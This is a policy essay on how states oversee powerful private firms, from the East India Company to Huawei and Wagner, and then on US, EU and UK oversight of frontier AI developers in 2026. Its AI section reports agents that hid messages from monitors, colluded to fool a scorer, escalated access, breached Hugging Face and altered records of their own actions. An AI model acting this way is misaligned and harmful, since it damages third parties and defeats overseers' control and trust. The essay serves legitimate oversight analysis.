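An intelligence agency belongs to the state, but a private company has owners who expect a profit and managers whom no minister appointed, and it can sometimes refuse to sell to the government. In Weimar Germany, private arms firms helped the army avoid parliamentary oversight. In other countries, ministers wanted to control the company itself. The oldest large case is the East India Company, a trading firm that conquered much of India.

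### The East India Company, 1773 to 1858

The East India Company received its royal charter in 1600. In 1765 it took over the finances of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and it soon had an army of about 30,000 men. The company's employees made enormous private fortunes while the company went broke, according to the legal history *Government of India*. In July 1772 the directors admitted that the company was nearly £1.3 million short for the next three months, and in August they asked the prime minister, Lord North, for a loan.

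Parliament used the East India Company's need for money to impose conditions. In 1773 it lent the company £1.4 million, capped the dividend at 6 per cent until the loan was repaid, and made the company submit accounts to the Treasury every half-year. That year's Regulating Act named a governor-general and four councillors for Bengal and provided for a royal court in Calcutta. The directors had to give ministers copies of the letters they received from India about revenue, government and the army.

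Chandra (1932), in *The Relations between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners*, notes that under this arrangement ministers saw the letters that came from India but not the orders that the directors sent back. Parliament corrected this in 1781, but ministers' control remained nominal. The royal court had little more power over the company. When its sheriff tried to serve a writ on an Indian landholder, the company's soldiers drove him off on the council's orders, and the authorities in London did not object. When the House of Commons called for the recall of Warren Hastings, the governor-general, the directors agreed but the shareholders refused. Many of the shareholders had worked for the company in India.

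In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to hand the East India Company's political powers to seven commissioners named by Parliament. The House of Lords rejected his bill after King George III intervened against it. William Pitt's act of 1784 left the company in place but put it under a Board of Control of six privy councillors, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer.

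The board had free access to the company's papers. The directors had to submit every despatch on government, war or revenue before it went to India. The board had fourteen days to approve or alter it, and the directors had to send the altered version. If they failed to draft a despatch that the board wanted, the board could write it and order them to send it. Secret orders on war and peace went through a committee of three directors, who could not tell their colleagues. The directors kept control of the company's trade and most appointments, and could recall a governor-general.

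Chandra found few open conflicts in the decades that followed. The board's president met the company's chairman and deputy chairman every week, and the two sides exchanged drafts informally before the official submission. Ministers also got their own candidates appointed as governors, although the 1784 act left the choice to the directors. When the directors resisted, they could do little. In a dispute over a payment to an officer, Major Hart, they signed a despatch they strongly opposed, and the shareholders later debated whether the directors should have gone to prison rather than sign.

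The board was not always impartial. Within months of its creation, it ordered the company to accept large debts that the Nawab of Arcot, an Indian ally, owed to private British creditors, before the directors had checked the claims. Edmund Burke accused ministers of rewarding creditors who controlled votes in the Commons.

Parliament ended the East India Company's trade in 1833 and left it to govern India. Indian soldiers of its Bengal army rebelled in May 1857, and in February 1858 Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, proposed to transfer the government of India to the Crown. In his speech, recorded in Hansard, he objected to "a conflict of responsibility" and did not accuse the company of misconduct. Despatches moved between two offices at opposite ends of London, each altering the other's work. The directors could recall a governor-general whom the Crown had approved. Ministers had to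 answer in Parliament for decisions they had not made, such as the hiring of troopships. In 1853, a speaker in Hansard's *Government of India Bill* had called the directors "nothing but a screen" that hid the real government.

Thomas Baring, an MP who opposed the bill, argued that it would remove a useful check. According to The Spectator, he complained that an independent body would lose the power to recall a governor-general, and that a dependent one would now revise the despatches. He was right about the loss of independence, but the directors had little left by 1858. Palmerston fell from office soon afterwards over an unrelated matter, and the next government passed its own transfer act in August.

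The government took over the East India Company partly because the Board of Control had controlled it so successfully. Ministers already decided the important questions, so the company mostly added delay and made it harder to know whom to blame. Palmerston told the Commons that the main change for India would be the signature on the next despatch.

### Outside directors at foreign-owned defence contractors

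American law lets foreigners own defence contractors, but a company needs a facility security clearance to do classified work. The government will not clear a foreign-owned company unless the owner accepts limits on its influence. These limits are part of the National Industrial Security Program, created by a 1993 executive order, and the Pentagon's security agency enforces them for most contractors.

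Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps some seats on the American company's board, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. These outside directors are American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to either company, and the government approves each of them. A permanent committee of cleared directors supervises the protection of secrets, including visits and electronic communications between the two companies. A proxy agreement is stricter because the parent hands its voting rights to cleared Americans, who run the business almost as if it were independent. The parent still receives the profits and has a say in a few decisions, such as a sale or a merger.

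BAE Systems, a British company, owns one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers under a special security agreement. BAE's chief executive, Mike Turner, said in 2006 that he could see the American business's financial results but that many of its technologies and programmes were hidden from him. The agreement therefore seems to achieve its main purpose of keeping sensitive work from the foreign owner. BAE accepted it because access to the American market was worth the loss of control.

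Government oversight of these arrangements has been weaker than the arrangements themselves. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon could not ensure sufficient oversight of foreign-owned contractors. The Pentagon did not systematically collect the information it needed, and its inspectors often lacked the training to understand complicated ownership. Revoking BAE's clearance, the final penalty, would also hurt the army, which gets its Bradley fighting vehicles from the company. The outside directors are responsible only for protecting secrets from a foreign owner, not for judging whether the company's American managers are serving the public.

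### The centre that examined Huawei

Britain did not fully trust Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in British telephone networks, so it tried to inspect the company's products. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the government. Huawei paid for the centre, but the experts there worked independently of the company, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

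An oversight board was added in 2014 to check that the centre was competent and independent. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff in 2018 and completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of larger network systems. The auditors found no major concerns.

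The centre's findings became steadily worse for Huawei. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board told the government that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. By 2019 the board could give "only limited assurance", and it reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the faults described the year before. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the faults. The South China Morning Post quotes the board as saying that its findings concerned "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene". Many different attackers could exploit such faults, so a careless supplier could be dangerous even if it was loyal. The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance", according to Converge Digest.

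For years, inspectors also could not confirm that the Huawei source code they read matched the software running in British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded progress on this problem and on several individual faults, but no overall improvement in quality during 2020. The Board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined.

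That complaint points to the design's main weakness, which was that the centre existed by agreement with Huawei and could not order it to repair anything. In July 2020 Britain decided to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of that year and to remove what it had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions had cut off Huawei's supply of chips, which would have made its products still harder to assess. The Telecommunications (Security) Act of 2021 then gave ministers the power to bind network operators, and ministers used it in October 2022.

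Inspection gave ministers detailed public evidence from people who had read Huawei's code, but it did not improve the company's engineering, at least not quickly. Ministers could act on the evidence because Ericsson and Nokia sold similar equipment, although replacing Huawei's was slow and expensive.

### Government directors and special shares

Governments have also tried to influence companies by appointing some of their directors. In 1962, Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a private company to run the country's international satellite links. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent. Telephone companies and other carriers chose six, and the remaining shareholders chose six.

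The three presidential directors had no veto and could easily be outvoted. The law did not clearly define how their duties differed from those of the other directors, who had to serve the company's interests. Comsat launched the first commercial communications satellite in 1965 and did well for decades, but it is hard to point to a major decision that the three directors changed. The government had more influence through the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat's prices, and through the State Department, which guided Comsat's dealings with other countries.

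When Britain privatised its aircraft and engine makers in the 1980s, it kept a veto through one special share in each company, with a face value of £1. Each company's articles of association define the share's powers. At what is now BAE Systems, no foreign investor may hold more than 15 per cent of the votes, and the chief executive and most directors must be British. The company cannot change those rules without the government's consent.

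In 2012 BAE wanted to merge with EADS, the European group that made Airbus aircraft. British ministers said they would use the special share to block the deal unless it met their conditions. The talks failed that October, mainly because of German objections, so Britain never had to test its veto. A special share costs little and lasts indefinitely. It gives ministers a say over ownership, but no information about whether the company's engines are safe or its projects honestly priced.

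The American government got a broader veto when Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in June 2025. President Trump approved the purchase under the law on foreign takeovers, on condition that Nippon Steel signed a national-security agreement and gave the government a "golden share". US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters, shift jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants. The government can also appoint one director. That September the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after the administration objected and, according to press reports, threatened to use the share.

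This quickly achieved what the government wanted. But the consent rights belong to Trump by name while he is president, and pass to government departments afterwards. The company therefore has to satisfy one politician, who can trade his consent for something else without explaining himself to Congress.

China's small stakes involve the state more closely in companies' daily business. In April 2021 a state-backed firm took a 1 per cent stake in a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The seat went to an official with experience of internet regulation. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. ByteDance says its arrangement is required for Chinese media licences and has no effect on TikTok abroad.

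Outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference these directors make, because Chinese technology firms have many other reasons to obey the Communist Party. The board seat at least lets the state learn of a company's plans early, though this is state control and hardly counts as civilian oversight.

### Examiners inside the banks

Large American banks have resident inspectors, much as nuclear plants do. The National Bank Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC keeps teams at the biggest banks all year. It can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its managers. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own the banks.

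Wells Fargo shows both the limits and the strength of this system. The bank set its branch staff very high sales targets, and they opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that there were perhaps 3.5 million of these. In 2010 the OCC's senior examiner at the bank questioned a top manager about some 700 internal complaints that staff were cheating the sales system. The OCC admitted in a 2017 review that it had not followed this up properly. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the pressure on staff in December 2013, but the bank was not fined until September 2016, when the fines totalled $185 million.

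The examiners had the access they needed and heard the warning, so more access would have changed little. They needed to check the manager's answer against the complaints. The OCC moves its lead examiners between banks every five years, but rotation does not help if new examiners never learn what their predecessors heard.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had repaired its management and controls. No regulator could credibly have threatened to close a bank of that size, because the closure might have caused a financial crisis. The cap on growth hurt the owners but let customers keep their accounts, so the Federal Reserve could keep it in force for over seven years, until June 2025.

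### Wagner's mutiny

Companies that sell armed force are harder to punish. The United States and its allies hired them in huge numbers after 2001. *How Blackwater Takes Uncle Sam for a Ride* (Fahn and Hadjer, 2014) models how a state can get good work from such a company. The state cannot watch the company's effort in the field and sees only whether the task succeeded. It can reward success with future contracts, but in the model it can punish failure only by not hiring the company again.

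The model implies that a state may rationally hire a company it expects to do worse than its own soldiers, because the company is cheaper and its casualties do politicians less harm. It also implies that a state with few troops of its own can promise future work more credibly. Because such a state depends on the company, its threat to stop hiring is less credible. Fahn and Hadjer mention Blackwater, whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in 2007. The company lost its government contracts in Iraq and won new ones in Afghanistan.

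Wagner, a Russian company led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, became an army and later mutinied. It had tanks and artillery, recruited prisoners, and did much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. It had no proper legal basis, since Russia's criminal code forbids mercenary activity. But President Vladimir Putin said after the mutiny that the state had fully funded it, with about 86 billion roubles (around a billion dollars) between May 2022 and May 2023.

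In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, but Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and an armed column drove towards Moscow and shot down several Russian aircraft. The column turned back the same day, after the president of Belarus helped negotiate a deal. Three days later the security service closed the criminal case. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August.

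Those events are well documented, but several claims about them remain uncertain. Prigozhin said he was responding to a deadly missile strike by the ministry on his camps. The ministry denied the strike, and no good evidence of it has appeared. He claimed to have 25,000 men, but outside estimates of how many took part were much lower. The Kremlin first said he would leave for Belarus, then disclosed that Putin had met him and his commanders in Moscow on 29 June. The cause of the crash is still disputed. American officials suspected an explosion on board, Putin suggested that hand grenades had gone off, and the Kremlin denied ordering his killing.

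In terms of the obedience condition, the ministry's deadline gave Prigozhin much more to gain by disobeying, because he would have lost his army if he had obeyed. The state had let him build that army even though it had no legal way to discipline it short of force. After the mutiny, the state moved many of his fighters and much of his African business into units under the defence ministry, taking over Wagner as Britain had taken over the East India Company.

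### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX supplied its Starlink satellite internet to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian troops soon depended on it to communicate and to guide drones. SpaceX could decide where the service worked. Elon Musk, who controls the company, answered to no Ukrainian authority, and at first no American military contract specified what service Ukraine could expect.

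Musk refused service off Crimea in September 2022 (Brooks dates this to 2023), when Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk made the refusal widely known a year later. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it, and Isaacson corrected his account. In the corrected version, Musk, a private citizen, still decided whether an ally's attack could go ahead, and he refused because he feared it would start a wider war.

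In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious allegation, that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during the counter-offensive of autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact as a result. Reuters relied on people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the story inaccurate. The evidence for a later restriction is firmer, because SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly in February 2023 that the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

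Musk had some reasonable grounds for caution, since SpaceX had offered a civilian service and its satellites could have become targets. But an elected government should normally weigh the risk of war with Russia, and here the decision fell to the company's owner because nobody had arranged otherwise. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. A contract gives the government clearer rights, but the Pentagon still had no quick way to get another network with the same capacity.

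### What the successes shared

| Case | Continuous access | Legal power | Alternative supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company after 1784 | Yes, through its despatches | Yes | The state itself, eventually | Ministers usually prevailed, then took over |
| BAE's American business | Yes, through cleared directors | Yes | For some products | The parent cannot see much of the secret work |
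| Huawei in Britain | Yes, with some limits | Only from 2021 | Yes | Inspectors found faults, and ministers ordered removal |
| Wells Fargo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow discovery, then a lasting penalty |
| Wagner | Unclear | Very little | The regular army, in part | Mutiny |
| Starlink in 2022 | No | None for Ukraine | No | The owner set the limits |

The successful cases mostly combined continuous access, legal power and an alternative supplier. Access and legal power let a state detect and punish violations, and an alternative supplier makes the threat of punishment believable. Britain could do without Huawei, so it had more leverage over the company than Ukraine had over Starlink, without which Ukraine could not fight as well.

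This pattern comes from a handful of cases and has exceptions. The American government stopped US Steel's plan in Granite City without inspectors, because a steel plant's closure is easy to see. Inspectors' access matters much more when the danger is inside software or a bank's accounts. A partial penalty can also make up for the lack of an alternative, as when regulators capped the growth of Wells Fargo, which was too large to close.

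Legislators can give a government access to a company and legal power over it within a year or two. Developing an alternative supplier takes much longer and usually means paying for capacity that looks wasteful until a dispute arises. In 2020, the British government could turn to two other large equipment makers mainly because network operators had kept buying from them.

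## Who oversees the leading AI developers at the end of 2026?

A handful of American companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, government testers see these models before release only if the companies agree, and no federal law lets an official halt a dangerous model. In June 2026 the government forced one developer to take a model offline, but it used rules Congress had meant for exports. The European Commission has clearer powers, though only over models that reach the European market.

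### Why these companies matter to national security

OpenAI grades its own models by the harm they could do. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. A state would normally keep such an ability inside an intelligence agency. OpenAI limited the full version to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

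Outside tests matter because a company might exaggerate the power of a product it wants to sell. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off and reported the results on 28 September. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra went outside its assigned task and, without being asked, attacked other systems by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the runs were simulated and lacked the usual safeguards, the results are better evidence of what the model can do than of the risk from the version on sale.

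### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the attack to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden access.

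On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, and advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the store, blocked the flaws it knew about, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

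The next day, agents built a new board by hiding messages in folder names. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they worked together to fool the program that scored them. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

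Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after a separate alert, and disclosed this the next day. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

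OpenAI had better access to these agents than any outside inspector could expect, and its own tools raised an alarm two weeks before the attack. Like the bank examiners at Wells Fargo, the people who received the warning did not follow it up properly. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so inspectors who examine only models about to go on sale would not have seen it.

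### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* six weeks before the attack. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses those tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

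All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the administration earlier considered a 90-day review period.

The agencies completed the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. They could not tell which models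 it covers, or whether it bans developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect the British institute. There are good reasons to classify the tests, which could help an attacker. It is harder to see why the procedure has to be secret, and while it is, neither voters nor most legislators can tell whether a developer has followed it.

Developers also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Evaluators can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May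 2026.

CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it. It also has trouble finding independent experts. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes how Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares to take the post. Most people who understand these models well have worked for one of the developers, so a government that excludes them will have few qualified candidates.

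### How the government stopped a model anyway

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) cites Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

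An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules "a strained fit" for this purpose. The Biden administration had planned a control category to cover the models directly, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision for following no formal test or agreed threshold. Because the Trump administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it acted out of concern for safety or hostility to the company.

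OpenAI soon came under pressure too. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. On the same day, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order had in effect created a compulsory licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, came to the same conclusion in August, so this is not simply a partisan complaint.

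The executive can probably stop the release of a model, because developers need its goodwill. But companies have no obvious place to appeal a ban, and they do not know in advance what will trigger one, so the threat of a ban is a poor deterrent.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and centred on internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

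Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. As director, Clayton also heads the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which decides which models the June order covers. The NSA has its own uses for a model that can break into foreign networks. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, as it both promoted and regulated reactors.

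The companies accepted their first deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

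Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal safeguards. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed what they should check. The companies will also choose the auditors. Under the commitments announced on 3 December, the auditors do not have to publish anything, unlike the government-chaired board that supervised Huawei's British centre.

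### State laws, Brussels and London

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and protect employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. These duties work as a fire alarm, in the sense used for Congress and its agencies, but the state cannot inspect a model or stop one. A loss of control counts as a serious incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face attack would have qualified only under another clause, on models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls.

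New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. These state laws could lose force if Congress replaces state rules with federal ones.

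The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it could first enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

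The AI Act has two gaps for national security. It does not apply to AI systems that states use exclusively for defence or national security, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The second exemption would probably have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. A developer could also respond to an order by keeping a model out of Europe, which would protect Europeans from the product but not from an attack by agents running in California.

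The UK AI Security Institute has skilled staff and early access to some models, but no legal power to demand that access. A British government update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill that would change this. The institute can publish what it finds, as it did with Astra, but a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

### Boards and embedded evaluators

A company's directors can see everything in the company, stop any model and dismiss any manager. Some developers have tried to make their boards less dependent on shareholders. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a safety committee can block a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose most of the board. But at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. None of these boards answers to the public, and they learn about problems mainly from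 management. If the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board in early July, the company's directors are very unlikely to have known either.

An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff, could give outsiders some of the same information. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary, so either company can withdraw its promise.

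METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what such access can achieve. The two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. They found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team examined, although only on a small scale. An inspector who relied on ordinary logs might have missed this.

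OpenAI decided which questions the visitors could investigate. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing else important was removed without disclosure. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

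METR's work also depends on good relations with the developers, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that this concern affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data.

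### Who can do what

| Body or arrangement | Can it demand access? | Can it stop a model? | Can it punish? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order (NSA and other agencies) | No | No | No | Framework complete, still unpublished in mid-October |
| CAISI | No, it relies on agreements | No | No | Tests models from five developers |
| US export controls | No | Yes in practice, on disputed legal grounds | Yes, for breaking the controls | Lifted from Anthropic's models in June |
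| White House accord | No | No | No | First deadline is 31 December |
| California | Only to reports | No | Yes, with fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Only to reports | No | Yes, with fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, in the EU market | Yes, with large fines | Has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | Tests models by agreement |
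| Company boards | Yes | Yes | Yes, by dismissing managers | In place, but internal |

### The case for voluntary arrangements

People who prefer voluntary testing say that it already works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that CAISI evaluates models rigorously. It says developers could agree to share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would let the government identify threats and respond without a new law. The institute also warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Stratfor thinks that limits on releases could hurt American competitiveness by slowing innovation and helping Chinese rivals.

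METR's experience provides another argument against regulation, although METR itself does not oppose it. OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of an embarrassing failure. A company that expected those transcripts to lead to a fine would probably have consulted its lawyers before sharing them.

The argument about speed is good, because CAISI completed dozens of evaluations while Congress passed nothing. The warning about political power is a less convincing defence of the present system. In June the administration used its power over two developers without a published standard, which is the kind of abuse the James Madison Institute fears from a licensing law. A statute with clear criteria and a right of appeal could limit that power as well as create it. Voluntary access is also least reliable when it is most needed, because a developer with something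 serious to hide has the strongest reason to refuse.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, objects on more practical grounds. According to MeriTalk, he accepts that outside testing organisations can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

### Bills before Congress

Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its release, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for this review and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model,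 but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

That last rule protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means a shortage of NSA reviewers could let a dangerous model through. The review begins only when a developer wants to release a model, so it would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would reach further inside the companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), developers would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power covers internal use, the government could stop a prototype inside a laboratory.

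Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is now revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The emergency shutdown bill, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers to be able to switch off their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. But Hugging Face's intruders needed only three days, so the fines would matter less than how quickly officials learned of the emergency, and the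 bill depends on some other law to provide that information.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further by banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

These bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 30 more representatives and 11 more senators if everyone votes. Trump has repeatedly argued that AI needs little regulation, so a law will probably need either his consent or substantial Republican support.

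### A committee for AI?

Several Democrats want one committee to concentrate on AI. In November Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen went further and promised a bipartisan joint committee. He also wanted to require independent evaluation of the leading developers and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until 1995 (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). The Center for American Progress supports a joint committee because it considers the automation of AI research an urgent danger (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, 2026).

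Existing committee leaders have been much less enthusiastic. According to WFTV, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see what the new committee would cover. In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

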